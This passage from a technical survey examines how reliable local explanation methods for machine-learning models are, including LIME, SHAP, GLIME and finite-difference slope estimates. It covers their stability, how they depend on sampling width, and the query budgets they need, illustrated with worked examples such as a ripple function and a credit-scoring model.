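$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big(x_j + 0.1\sin(50x_j)\big)$$

Each feature contributes a straight line with a small wave on top. The wave never moves a feature's contribution by more than 0.1, but it repeats every 0.126 units, so the slope swings between −4 and 6. Although the function rises overall, its slope along any one feature is negative at about 44 per cent of that feature's values. The slope LIME estimates can therefore depend heavily on its neighbourhood width.

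With one fixed baseline, the ripple function is additive over masks. Each feature has only two possible contributions, one at its own value and one at the baseline, and neither depends on the other features. The interaction order is therefore one, and *d* + 1 masks (the empty mask and one for each feature alone) are enough to find every Shapley value exactly.

The product of ten inputs, *f(x)* = *x*₁*x*₂⋯*x*₁₀, is a smooth polynomial. At the point where every input is +1, reducing one input to 0.99 reduces the output from 1 to 0.99. With unlimited queries, LIME using normally distributed noise around this point gives every feature a slope of 1.

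With a baseline of −1 for every feature, however, the output is +1 if the mask replaces an even number of features and −1 if it replaces an odd number. This is the parity function. Changing any single feature flips its sign, so its sensitivity and interaction order are both ten, the highest possible.

A linear fit that weights all masks equally gives every feature a coefficient of zero, even though replacing any one feature reverses the output. Of the 512 masks that keep a given feature, half return +1 and half return −1, and the same is true of the 512 that replace it, so both averages are zero. The exact Shapley values are also zero, because the output is +1 at both the explained input and the baseline, and the ten features are interchangeable.

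| | Ripple, ten features | Product of ten inputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope along one feature | 6 | 1 |
| Largest curvature | 250 | 9 |
| Interaction order over masks | 1 | 10 |
| *R*² of a linear fit over all masks | 1 | 0 |

### Stable Shapley values from smooth models

Khan and colleagues connect the smoothness of a model to the stability of its explanations. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that its explanations of two random inputs, no more than *r* apart, differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. Their main theorem shows how large λ has to be for Shapley values. If the model has Lipschitz constant *L*, then

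$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p \le 2\,d^{1/p}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_p$$

where *p* selects the type of distance, with *p* = 2 for ordinary straight-line distance.

The proof starts by subtracting one Shapley formula from the other. For feature *i*, this gives

$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x') = \sum_S w_S\Big(\big[f(x_{S\cup i})-f(x'_{S\cup i})\big]-\big[f(x_S)-f(x'_S)\big]\Big)$$

Here *x*_*S* is the input with every feature outside *S* set to the baseline, and the weights *w*_*S* add up to one. Both inputs receive the same baseline values, so masking cannot move them further apart. The term in each square bracket is therefore at most *L* times the original distance, and the score for one feature changes by at most 2*L* times that distance. Combining *d* scores into one distance multiplies the bound by *d*^(1/*p*).

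The bound can be very loose. With ten features and straight-line distance, the ripple function has an *L* of about 19, so the theorem limits the change in the explanation to 120 times the distance between two inputs. The actual change is never more than six times that distance, because each score depends on only one feature.

Khan and colleagues also state a version of the result for models that are smooth only for most pairs of inputs. This version is less secure because its proof treats a masked input as rough only if the original input was, although masked inputs may look nothing like the data. For example, a model could give every real applicant almost the same score and still change sharply between applicants whose income a mask has set to zero. The Shapley values would then vary a great deal, even though the model is smooth on real data.

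To test the connection, they trained a four-layer network with strong, weak or no limits on its Lipschitz constant. The stronger the limit, the smaller the λ at which astuteness reached 1. Stronger limits also reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits, test accuracy was 97.6 per cent without a limit, 96.9 per cent with a weak one and 80.9 per cent with a strong one. On small colour photographs, the figures were 49.7, 49.1 and 32.8 per cent. A weak limit therefore seems acceptable, but a strong one gives stable explanations of a much less accurate model.

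They also compared measured astuteness with the lower limit their theory predicts, averaging both over a range of λ. On one synthetic dataset, SHAP's measured astuteness was 0.994 against a predicted limit of 0.950 with a linear classifier, but 0.945 against 0.184 with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries. The explanations were often much more stable than the theory guarantees. However, they used a loose standard for which inputs count as similar, setting *r* to the median distance between training inputs, so about half of all pairs qualified.

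Astuteness also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten makes any explainer more astute, and an explainer that always returns zeros is perfectly astute. This makes it hard to interpret Khan and colleagues' comparison of LIME and SHAP on four benchmark datasets. LIME was more astute on all four with a neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of them with logistic regression.

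### Exact scores and sampled scores

The theorem limits how much exact Shapley values change from one input to another, but not the sampling error at either input, which can be much larger or smaller than that change. In the product example, moving all ten inputs from 1 to 0.99 changes each exact score from 0 to about −0.01. But each time a feature joins a group, the output changes by +2 or −2, so an average of 100 randomly sampled contributions is typically off by 0.2, about twenty times the change in the exact score. For the ripple function, by contrast, eleven masks give exact scores for all ten features, yet raising one feature from 1 to 1.01 can raise its score by almost 0.06.

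In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) treat the two questions separately for a simplified LIME. This version draws copies from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the input, weights them equally, and uses neither binning nor feature selection. They prove that with unlimited queries it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, a method that uses the model's internals to average its slope over random nearby points. In the debt example with σ = 1, both would give −15.5, the average of slopes that range from −8 at the applicant's debt to much steeper values further away.

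Averaging also makes the explanation stable, because the neighbourhoods of two nearby inputs largely overlap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the scores change by at most *G*/(2σ) times the distance between two inputs, where *G* is the model's steepest slope. That limit is too low. For |*x*| with σ = 0.1, the averaged slope rises from −0.68 at −0.1 to 0.68 at 0.1, a change of 6.8 times the distance, but the stated limit is 5. The same line of proof supports *G*/σ, which is 10 here. With this correction, a wider neighbourhood still makes explanations more stable, and the limit still does not grow with the number of features. The limit doesn't apply to decision trees, whose jumps have no finite slope.

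For a given accuracy, their guarantee for SmoothGrad requires a number of samples that grows with the logarithm of *d*. Their guarantee for LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, requires about *d* times as many. Both methods use random samples to approximate an average over the whole neighbourhood, typically with limited precision, as *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) points out for SmoothGrad.

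In experiments on small, smooth networks with 2 to 15 features, about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely. Agarwal and colleagues then compared explanations of each input with those of ten close neighbours. The differences shrank towards zero as the number of samples grew, so most of the apparent instability between neighbours at low sample counts was sampling error.

### Should explanations of a rugged model vary?

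As the example of |*x*| showed, an explanation that stays the same while the model changes is less accurate. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) raises this objection to its own test. The test searches near each input for the largest change in explanation relative to the distance moved, and it found nearly identical inputs with considerably different LIME and SHAP explanations. Many of the models were random forests, so jumps in the models may have caused some of the differences. Sampling error may have caused others, because the test magnifies it by dividing by a small distance. If two runs differ by 0.05 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio is 5 even when the exact explanations are identical.

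Their answer to the objection depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that affected the output, including background noise in a photograph. Someone trying to learn about the subject of the photograph is better served by an explanation that omits unstable influences, and that explanation may need to be more stable than the model itself.

Many stability tests try to avoid the problem by comparing only inputs with the same predicted class. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that this is a weak safeguard because, with two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same answer half the time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes another definition of stability, which counts only small changes to unimportant features. This is a fairer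 test of the explainer, but the tester must already know which features are unimportant, which is often what the explanation was meant to reveal.

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose dividing the change in explanation by the change in the model's behaviour. They measure behaviour by the network's internal activity or, when only queries are available, by its output before the final conversion to a class. But points with similar outputs can have different slopes. The function |*x*| has the same output at −0.1 and 0.1 but opposite slopes, so the output-based measure would rate a correct explanation as extremely unstable.

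Jobson, in *Want robust explanations?* (2022), goes further and suggests that LIME's instability comes from jaggedness in the model and not from LIME. To test this, Jobson smoothed a random forest for house prices by averaging its output over 100 noisy copies of each input. The average worst-case ratio of change in LIME's explanation to change in input fell from 2.78 to 2.60. This is a fall of only 6 per cent on one dataset, though Jobson calls it substantial, and the paper gives no figure for the variation between reruns. The smoothing may have been too mild. Much of the instability also probably came from LIME, since binning and the choice of only three features can both make explanations change abruptly. Khan and colleagues note that binning can give two almost identical inputs completely different explanations even when the model is smooth.

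The method also requires many queries. With 5,000 LIME samples, averaging over 100 copies takes 500,000 queries per explanation. The result explains the smoothed forest, not the original forest that made the prediction.

Variation alone does not show that an explainer is unreliable, so the objection is correct on that point, but variation that comes from sampling is still a fault. If the explanations for two similar applicants differ much more than repeated runs for either applicant, and the gap does not change when binning and feature selection are turned off, the model is the likely cause. A bank would then have good reason to examine why its model treats the two applicants differently, and a more stable explainer could hide the problem.

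## How wide to sample around the input

The slope in a linear explanation depends on how far from the input the explainer samples. In the debt example, the slope is −8 points per standard deviation when every copy lies very close to the applicant's actual debt, and −15.5 when the copies follow a normal distribution one standard deviation wide. Narrow sampling keeps the surrogate close to the model's behaviour at the input, but the outputs then differ so little that rounding or noise can hide the differences. The differences are larger with wide sampling, but the slope then also reflects the model's behaviour for people unlike the applicant.

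Most users keep the software's default width. For tabular data, LIME weights its copies with a default kernel width of 0.75√*d*, where *d* is the number of features, according to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018). The distance between random points also grows as √*d*, so a typical copy keeps about the same weight regardless of the number of features. These weights narrow the neighbourhood very little. With 12 features and copies spread one standard deviation around the input, they reduce the effective width to about nine-tenths of a standard deviation.

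*BayLIME* (2020) points out that changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the kernel width. In its simulation, narrower kernels recovered the known structure more clearly, but a user with real data has no known structure to compare against.

### Curvature against noise

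The trade-off has an exact form when a single feature varies and the explainer estimates the slope from two queries:

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x)}{h}$$

As before, curvature of at most *M* moves the output at *x* + *h* off the tangent line by no more than *Mh*²/2, which puts the slope off by at most *Mh*/2. Suppose rounding or noise can also shift each output by up to ε. The difference between two outputs can then be off by 2ε, and dividing by *h* magnifies this to 2ε/*h*. Together,

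$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{Mh}{2} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{h}$$

As the width *h* increases, the curvature term grows and the noise term shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at *h* = 2√(ε/*M*), which gives an error of at most 2√(*M*ε).

Querying at *x* + *h* and *x* − *h* does better on smooth models, because constant curvature shifts both outputs equally and cancels, leaving only the effect of changes in curvature. If the third derivative never exceeds *T* in size, the error bound becomes *Th*²/6 + ε/*h*, which is smallest at *h* = (3ε/*T*)^(1/3). *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives both results, though its summary table prints a 6 in place of the 3.

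Suppose the bank rounds scores to whole numbers, so ε is half a point. In the debt example *T* is 15, and the best width for the two-sided estimate is 0.46 standard deviations. The rounded scores at that distance are 44 and 52, so the estimated slope is −8.6, close to the true −8. At a width of 0.05 both scores round to 48, and debt seems to have no effect. At a width of 2 the scores are 12 and 84, and the estimated slope is −18. If the bank rounded to two decimal places instead, the best width would fall to 0.1, and the error in the slope would be at most 0.075.

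More queries help when the noise is random. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the noise adds about *s*/(*h*√*m*) to the error of a linear fit, so a larger budget allows a narrower neighbourhood. But on the debt curve, where the misfit error is proportional to *h*², halving the best width takes 64 times as many queries.

Berahas and colleagues' bounds also cover a rugged model if the user treats its jaggedness as noise around a smooth trend. The steps of the 100-tree forest described earlier stay within 0.05 points of a straight line with a slope of −10, so two queries, one 0.1 standard deviations to each side of the input, give that slope to within 0.5.

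### Finite differences and random directions

With *d* features, an explainer can move one feature at a time. This method, called finite differences, takes *d* + 1 queries if it moves each feature in one direction and 2*d* if it moves each in both. The alternative is to move all the features at once in *N* random directions *u* and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x+hu_i)-f(x)}{h}\,u_i$$

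This estimate can be computed from any number of queries, even fewer than *d*, and has become popular in reinforcement learning. But it is inaccurate even for a linear model without noise. A formula derived by Berahas and colleagues implies that its typical error with *N* random directions is √((*d* + 1)/*N*) times the length of the true slope. With 20 features, it takes 2,100 directions to reach an error of 10 per cent, while finite differences give the exact slopes from 21 queries. In their simulation with 32 features, 128 directions brought the error below 50 per cent only about half the time.

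Most of this loss comes from the averaging, not from the randomness of the directions. Each random direction mixes the effects of all the features, and averaging takes many directions to separate them. A least-squares fit solves for the separate effects, so it recovers a linear model exactly from the input and any *d* independent directions. LIME fits its surrogate by least squares and so avoids most of the loss. But some random directions nearly coincide, which makes the fit ill-conditioned, and small errors in the outputs then become large errors in the coefficients.

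Berahas and colleagues compared the methods at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions, adding noise of up to 0.0001 to each output. The table gives the percentage of points at which the error was less than half the true slope's length.

| Width | One-sided differences, *d* + 1 queries | Linear fit to random directions, *d* + 1 queries | Two-sided differences, 2*d* queries | Two-sided average over random directions, 16*d* queries |
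|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 63 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 25 | 91 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 59 | 38 | 81 | 77 |
| 0.0001 | 31 | 21 | 46 | 47 |

With noise, every method did best at an intermediate width. Two-sided differences worked best at a larger width than one-sided ones, as the formulas predict. Without noise, smaller widths were generally better for finite differences and the linear fit.

These functions were mostly smooth, which favours finite differences. Each slope depends on only one or two queries, so if a decision tree's output jumps between the points compared, the slope includes the whole jump. A fit to many scattered copies of the input spreads out the effect of any one jump but needs more queries.

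### Two slopes for one smooth function

The ripple function shows how far apart two defensible slopes can be. For one feature it is *f(x)* = *x* + 0.1 sin(50*x*), and its slope at zero is 6. Suppose an explainer draws copies from a normal distribution centred on zero with width *h*. With unlimited queries, least squares gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u f(u)]}{h^2} = \mathbb{E}[f'(u)] = 1 + 5\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(50u)] = 1 + 5e^{-1250h^2}$$

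The first equality holds because the fitted slope is the average of the model's slopes across the neighbourhood, as with the simplified LIME described earlier. The last step uses the average of a cosine under normal noise, which is exp(−(50*h*)²/2).

| Width *h* | Fitted slope | Fidelity (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.43 |
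| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Fidelity is high for narrow and wide neighbourhoods and low in between. Checking the surrogate with fresh queries would therefore reveal the poor fit at 0.05, but not whether a slope of 5.4 or 1.0 is the better explanation. A larger budget would not help choose between them either, because unlimited queries would give the same two slopes.

The choice of sampling width depends on the size of the change the user has in mind. Raising the feature from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.058, close to what a slope of 5.4 predicts. Raising it to 1 raises the output by 0.97, close to what a slope of 1 predicts. Raising it to 0.1 raises the output by only 0.004, which neither slope predicts, because the wave almost cancels the trend there. For changes of about this size, no single slope is a good explanation.

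The choice of width also depends on how precisely the user knows the input. If the feature is measured only to within 0.05, the user can't tell where on the wave the input lies, so the slope of 1 is more useful. A developer looking for overfitting would instead want the slope of 6, especially after finding that the slope becomes −4 when the feature rises by 0.063.

The right sampling width depends on what the user needs to know, even when the model is smooth. A smooth function has a definite slope at every point, but the user may need the slope over a wider range. The ripple function, for example, has derivatives of every order, and its fitted slope approaches 6 as the neighbourhood narrows, but that doesn't show that 6 is the slope the user needs. The debt curve has no ripple, and the right slope for an applicant still depends on how much debt they plan to pay off. Only a linear model gives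 the same slope at every width for every input.

### Sampling nearby instead of weighting distant copies

When a user chooses a narrow neighbourhood, LIME wastes queries because it draws copies widely and then gives the distant ones little weight. With 12 features and copies drawn one standard deviation wide, the chance that any of 5,000 copies falls within 0.2 standard deviations of the input on every feature is about one in 800,000, so a narrow kernel leaves almost no data to fit.

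The LIME software also adds a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero and dominates the fit when the total weight of the copies is small. Narrowing the kernel should make the explanation more local, but eventually every coefficient becomes zero, which *s-LIME* (2022) calls the paradox of small bandwidth. Drawing the copies close to the input avoids this. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, a surrogate fitted to samples from a small region had higher local fidelity than LIME, even when LIME's kernel width was tuned for each dataset.

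*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses the problem for images. At a kernel width of 0.25, the default for images, the paper's weighting formula divides a mask's weight by about nine million for each patch the mask removes. In a picture with 20 patches, a typical random mask removes ten and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one mask in 50,000 removes one patch or none. The few sampled masks that remove the fewest patches therefore outweigh all the others, and the ridge penalty outweighs those few. Which masks they are depends on the random seed, so the explanations change from run to run.

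GLIME builds the weights into the sampling distribution instead of applying them afterward, as LIME does. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights every mask equally. With unlimited queries, it gives the same explanation as LIME. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the input, so it needs no baseline value for missing patches.

Tan and colleagues tested LIME and two versions of GLIME on 100 photographs with ten seeds each. At the default width, two LIME runs with over 2,000 samples shared about 11 of their top 20 patches, while both versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's *R*² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher at every width tested.

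GLIME-Binomial's result at the default width is weak evidence for the method. By the formula above, it keeps each patch with a probability of 0.9999999, so a set of 400 masks for a picture with 20 patches has less than one chance in a thousand of altering the picture even once. Runs that query only the original picture will agree perfectly but provide no information about the patches. GLIME-Binomial's advantage at wider settings is better evidence. At a width of 0.5, about 30 per cent of masks for such a picture alter it, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME for similar stability.

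Tan and colleagues also prove that GLIME-Binomial converges with a number of samples that grows as exp(4/σ²), while their bound for LIME grows as exp(8/σ²) and has an extra factor of 2^(8*d*). They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but both bounds give sufficient budgets, not necessary ones, so the gap between them does not prove this. At the default width, even the smaller bound exceeds 10²⁷ samples.

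The *R*² comparison has a different weakness, because the two scores measure different tasks. LIME's score measures how well a surrogate predicts the effect of removing patches, while GLIME-Gauss's measures how well it predicts the effect of slight noise, which is usually easier. LIME also did better elsewhere, with an *R*² of up to 0.56 in Telnoff and colleagues' tests on scanned documents. The distance measure may explain part of the difference. LIME's image code uses cosine distance by default, which still gives a mask that removes half the patches a weight of about 0.5.

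The case against narrow weights remains strong. Dropping them made LIME clearly more stable at small widths. Dropping the ridge penalty helped only slightly, because a fit with almost no weight is unstable even without a penalty. In a small test, ten people rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding, and they gave GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. These ratings show that GLIME's explanations seemed more plausible, but they don't measure how accurately the explanations described the network.

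Tan and colleagues also found that explanations from noise of width σ were most accurate within a radius larger than σ. This is to be expected in many dimensions, because a sample with noise of width σ in each of *d* features typically lands σ√*d* from the input. With 100 features, an explanation from noise of width 0.1 therefore describes the model's behaviour about one unit away.

### Measuring how far an explanation holds

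A user can also fit an explanation first and then measure how far from the input it remains accurate. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) search for the largest box around the input in which the surrogate's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's. In most experiments, they set the tolerance at 0.25 for model outputs between 0 and 1.

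The Ecertify algorithm starts with a box and queries the model at up to *Q* points inside it. If the surrogate is within the tolerance at all of them, the algorithm doubles the box's half-width and checks only the newly added shell. If it finds a failure, it tries a smaller box, between the last one that passed and the failing point. After ten boxes it reports the largest that passed. The search therefore uses at most 10*Q* queries, a limit that ranged from 100 to 100,000 in the experiments.

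The simplest version spreads the queries evenly through the shell. A second version groups them around random centres. A third repeatedly drops the half of the centres where the surrogate does best, so that most queries go where a failure seems likely. Spreading the queries evenly was good enough for up to about 100 features, and the third version did best with around 10,000.

The guarantee rests on a short calculation. If the surrogate fails in a share *p* of the shell, the chance that *Q* evenly spread queries all miss the failures is

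$$(1-p)^Q \le e^{-Qp}$$

A search of 1,000 queries misses failures that fill one per cent of the shell only about once in 20,000 searches, but it misses failures that fill a tenth of a per cent 37 per cent of the time. The user does not know *p*, the share of the shell that failures fill. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the corresponding share from the errors at the points they have queried, but a small pocket of failures that no query has hit barely affects this estimate.

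Their own test shows the danger. They built a function for which the correct half-width is 1/*d*, or 0.1 with ten features. With 10,000 queries per box, even spreading gave an average half-width of 0.1, but the version with random centres gave 0.117. In the corners of a box with a half-width of 0.117, the surrogate is off by 0.29, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.25. Yet the estimated probability of having found the largest error to within 0.01 still rounded to 1.000.

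The correct half-width shrinks as *d* grows in this example because the surrogate's small errors on each feature add up in the corners. With 100 features, the explanation holds only if no feature moves by more than 0.01.

A trust region can save queries if the people inside it share one explanation. On a credit dataset with 23 features, sharing explanations took 80 per cent fewer queries than running LIME for everyone. But Dhurandhar and colleagues counted a person as covered if at least the top 60 per cent of features, as ranked by LIME, fell inside the box. When they required 80 per cent, the boxes covered almost nobody else. With the 60 per cent rule, average fidelity among the people covered stayed above the threshold, so the rule worked reasonably well on this dataset.

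If the user knows the model's Lipschitz constant *L*, part of the region needs no queries. A linear surrogate that is exact at the input stays within a tolerance τ up to a distance of at least τ/(*L* + *a*), where *a* is the length of its coefficient vector. This bound can be very conservative. For the ripple function, a slope of 5.4 and a tolerance of 0.05, it guarantees a distance of 0.0044, but the surrogate actually stays within tolerance up to 0.034.

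By this measure, the choice between the ripple function's two slopes depends on how much error the user can accept. If the user accepts an error of 0.05, the slope of 5.4 is accurate enough up to a distance of 0.034 from the input, but the slope of 1 only up to 0.010. If the user accepts an error of 0.1, the slope of 5.4 is accurate enough up to 0.042, and the slope of 1 at any distance.

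## Linear explanations when queries are few relative to features

With one feature, two queries are enough to draw a line, and the difficulty is choosing how far apart to place them. With fifty features, the explainer also has to work out which feature caused each change in the output, and a small number of queries may not provide enough information to do that.

### The threshold of *d* + 1 queries

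A linear function of *d* features has *d* slopes and an intercept, so *d* + 1 well-placed queries determine it exactly. The simplest well-placed set is the input plus one copy for each feature, with only that feature changed. Randomly changed copies almost always work too. But if debt rises by the same amount as income in every copy, no number of queries can separate their effects.

With fewer than *d* + 1 queries, infinitely many linear functions match every output. The regulariser, which is the explainer's penalty on large coefficients, then determines which one the user sees. Suppose the bank's model is exactly 48 + 9 × income − 14 × debt, with both features measured in standard deviations from the applicant's own figures. Three queries would reveal both slopes, but the explainer makes only two, the original application and one altered copy. If the copy has income one unit higher and debt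 two units higher, the score falls from 48 to 29. These two scores establish only that the income slope plus twice the debt slope equals −19.

A weak ridge penalty picks the pair of slopes with the smallest sum of squares, and a weak lasso penalty picks the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values. The table shows the results for this copy and a different one.

| Altered copy | Score | Ridge slopes (income, debt) | Lasso slopes (income, debt) |
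|---|---|---|---|
| income +1, debt +2 | 29 | −3.8, −7.6 | 0, −9.5 |
| income +2, debt +1 | 52 | 1.6, 0.8 | 2, 0 |

All four explanations match both queried outputs exactly but get the slopes badly wrong. With the first copy, ridge shrinks the debt slope from −14 to −7.6 and gives income the wrong sign. With the second copy, it gives debt the wrong sign and ranks it below income. Lasso wrongly sets one slope to zero with each copy, and with the second copy that slope is for debt, the feature that matters more.

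When there are many features and they vary independently across the altered copies, a weakly penalised ridge regression fitted to the input and *n* copies recovers, on average, a fraction *n*/*d* of each slope, where *d* is the number of features. For a linear model with 50 slopes of 1 and 25 copies, the estimates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about eight of them are negative. With 50 copies, all 50 estimates are exactly 1. The comparison by Pereira and colleagues spent 200 queries on at least 1,776 coefficients, so such a fit would recover about 11 per cent of each slope on average, even if the model were linear.

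### Fifty features with a ripple

Few models are exactly linear, and a small amount of misfit raises the necessary budget well above *d* + 1. For example, if the ripple function from earlier has 50 features and the copies are drawn from a normal distribution of width 0.1 around zero, unlimited queries would give every feature a slope of 1. Each feature's wave adds 0.005 to the variance of the output, so the 50 waves together add 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5.

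The wave is not random, but it repeats so often within this neighbourhood that it affects a linear fit much as independent noise would. Treating it as noise gives each slope a standard error of about

$$\frac{0.5}{0.1\sqrt{m-d-2}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{m-52}}$$

The number subtracted under the root accounts for estimating 50 slopes and an intercept at once. It hardly matters with 5,000 queries, but it removes most of a budget of 60.

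| Queries | Standard error of each slope | Slopes with the wrong sign, out of 50 | Chance of ranking a slope of 0.8 above a slope of 1 | Average slope with a ridge penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8 | 14 | 47% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 4 | 42% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0 | 19% | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0 | 2% | 0.98 |

With 60 queries, the reported slopes typically range from about −3 to 5, even though all 50 features have the same effect. Getting the signs right takes far fewer queries than getting the ranking right. With 1,000 queries, a linear explanation gets every sign right but still ranks two features with true slopes of 1 and 0.8 in the wrong order about one time in five.

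Because of the ripple, estimating the slopes with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2,552 queries, about fifty times the 51 that would give every slope exactly without it.

The last column assumes features measured in standard deviations and a ridge penalty of 1, which *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives as LIME's default. The penalty makes the slopes less erratic, but with 100 queries it also cuts them by more than half. Users may not notice this if they read only the ranking, but they will underestimate the effect of a planned change in debt if they multiply that change by the slope.

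Only testing on fresh queries reveals how poor these fits are. With 60 queries and no penalty, the *R*² is about 0.95 on the queries used for the fit but about −1.4 on fresh ones, far worse than predicting a constant. No linear surrogate can exceed an *R*² of 0.67 in this neighbourhood, so 0.95 is a sign of overfitting, but a user with an unfamiliar model would not know that limit.

Adding a few queries near the threshold can increase the error. A weak ridge fit to the input and 25 copies has a typical error of 1.0 per slope, compared with 1.8 for the unpenalised fit to 60 queries. But the ridge fit is only about as accurate as reporting zero for every feature, which would give an error of exactly 1.0.

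### When only a few features matter

If most slopes are zero, an explainer can work with far fewer than *d* + 1 queries. Suppose exactly one of 50 features affects a linear model's output. The explainer first raises every feature by one unit, and the output rises by 3. It then raises the first feature by one unit, the second by two, and so on, and the output rises by 51. Since 51/3 = 17, feature 17 has a slope of 3. *Compressed Sensing* (2010) contrasts two measurements of this kind with repeatedly halving the list of candidates, which takes about six queries for 50 features.

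Compressed sensing extends this idea to *k* features that matter out of *d*. The number of queries it needs grows roughly as *k* log(*d*/*k*) instead of *d*. The explainer makes random copies and then looks for slopes that match the outputs and are mostly zero, usually with the lasso:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\beta_j|$$

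Here *y*ᵢ is the model's output for copy *i*, *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* in that copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method works if the copies keep small groups of features distinguishable. This means that for any set of slopes with at most 2*k* nonzero entries, the size of the resulting output changes must be roughly proportional to the size of the slopes. *A data-driven framework for sparsity-enhanced surrogates with arbitrary mutually dependent randomness* (2018) states that recovery is then exact if at most *k* slopes are nonzero and the outputs have no noise, and that the error otherwise depends on the total size of the slopes outside the *k* largest. *Gradient Estimation with Simultaneous Perturbation and Compressive Sensing* (2015) applies the same idea to finding the slopes of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate.

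LIME already uses the lasso to select features, but usually not with so few queries relative to features. *s-LIME* describes the lasso as LIME's usual solver and presents the algorithm for cases where samples outnumber features.

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) derive a minimum query budget by counting information. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 features out of 50, so identifying the right five takes about 21 bits, or 21 yes-or-no answers. Each noisy output provides only a limited number of bits. Suppose only 5 features of the ripple function are active, each with its slope of 1 and its wave. By the same reasoning, a query at width 0.1 provides at most about three-quarters of a bit, so no method can reliably find the five with fewer than about 28 queries. If every slope matters and the user wants each one to a given precision, the minimum grows in proportion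 to *d*.

Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated 12 features of which 2 mattered, with slight noise. Trying every pair and keeping the one that fitted best began to succeed close to the minimum. The lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares on all 12 features needed the most. Trying every pair is easy with 12 features, but trying every set of five becomes impractical with several hundred.

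Curvature was harder to overcome than noise in their tests. With fewer queries than features, reducing the noise eventually let both the lasso and ridge regression find the right features. When a term for interactions between features replaced the noise, both methods kept making errors even where the linear part of the output was clearly stronger. However, their measure is strict and counts an explanation that finds four of the five important features as a failure, although many users would still find it useful.

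Sparse methods assume that the model depends on only a few features, and limiting the length of the explanation does not make that true. In the full ripple function, all 50 features matter equally. A surrogate with five features leaves out the other 45, whose combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.67, more than the ripple's 0.5. Which five it keeps depends on the random draw. Sparse recovery also fails when features are near-duplicates, such as salary and income tax.

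### Anchored explanations with few features

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study explanations in which at most *k* coefficients are nonzero and the surrogate matches the model exactly at the explained input, a condition they call anchoring. LIME guarantees only the limit on nonzero coefficients, while KernelSHAP guarantees anchoring but usually gives every feature a score.

The features are yes-or-no statements, coded as +1 and −1. In one example, a borrower receives an interest rate of 8 per cent. The explanation is that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11, which together give the rate.

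They judge an explanation *w* by two errors. The fidelity error *F* is a quarter of the surrogate's average squared error over the neighbourhood. The relevance error *R* covers only the altered inputs that the surrogate cannot tell apart from the original:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac14\big(f(z)-f(x)\big)^2 \,\middle|\, w\cdot z = w\cdot x\right]$$

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the chance that another borrower who fits the same explanation gets a different answer. An applicant told "your debt ratio is low and your credit history is short" would reasonably expect that chance to be small.

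Estimating *R* directly is difficult because it depends on a small and changing subset of inputs. For neural networks, finding the explanation with the smallest *R* is so hard that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise *F* and prove that, for anchored explanations,

$$R(w)\le (1+e^{-c})^k\,F(w)$$

Here *c* sets how tightly the copies cluster around the input. Each statement flips with probability 1/2 at *c* = 0, 0.27 at *c* = 1 and 0.15 at *c* = 1.75. A copy leaves all *k* selected statements unchanged with probability (1 + e^(−*c*))^(−*k*). Such copies contribute to *F* in proportion to that probability, so the error among them is at most *F* times the factor (1 + e^(−*c*))^*k*. For *k* = 5, the factor is 4.8 at *c* = 1 and 1.3 at *c* = 3.

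#### How many samples the theorem requires

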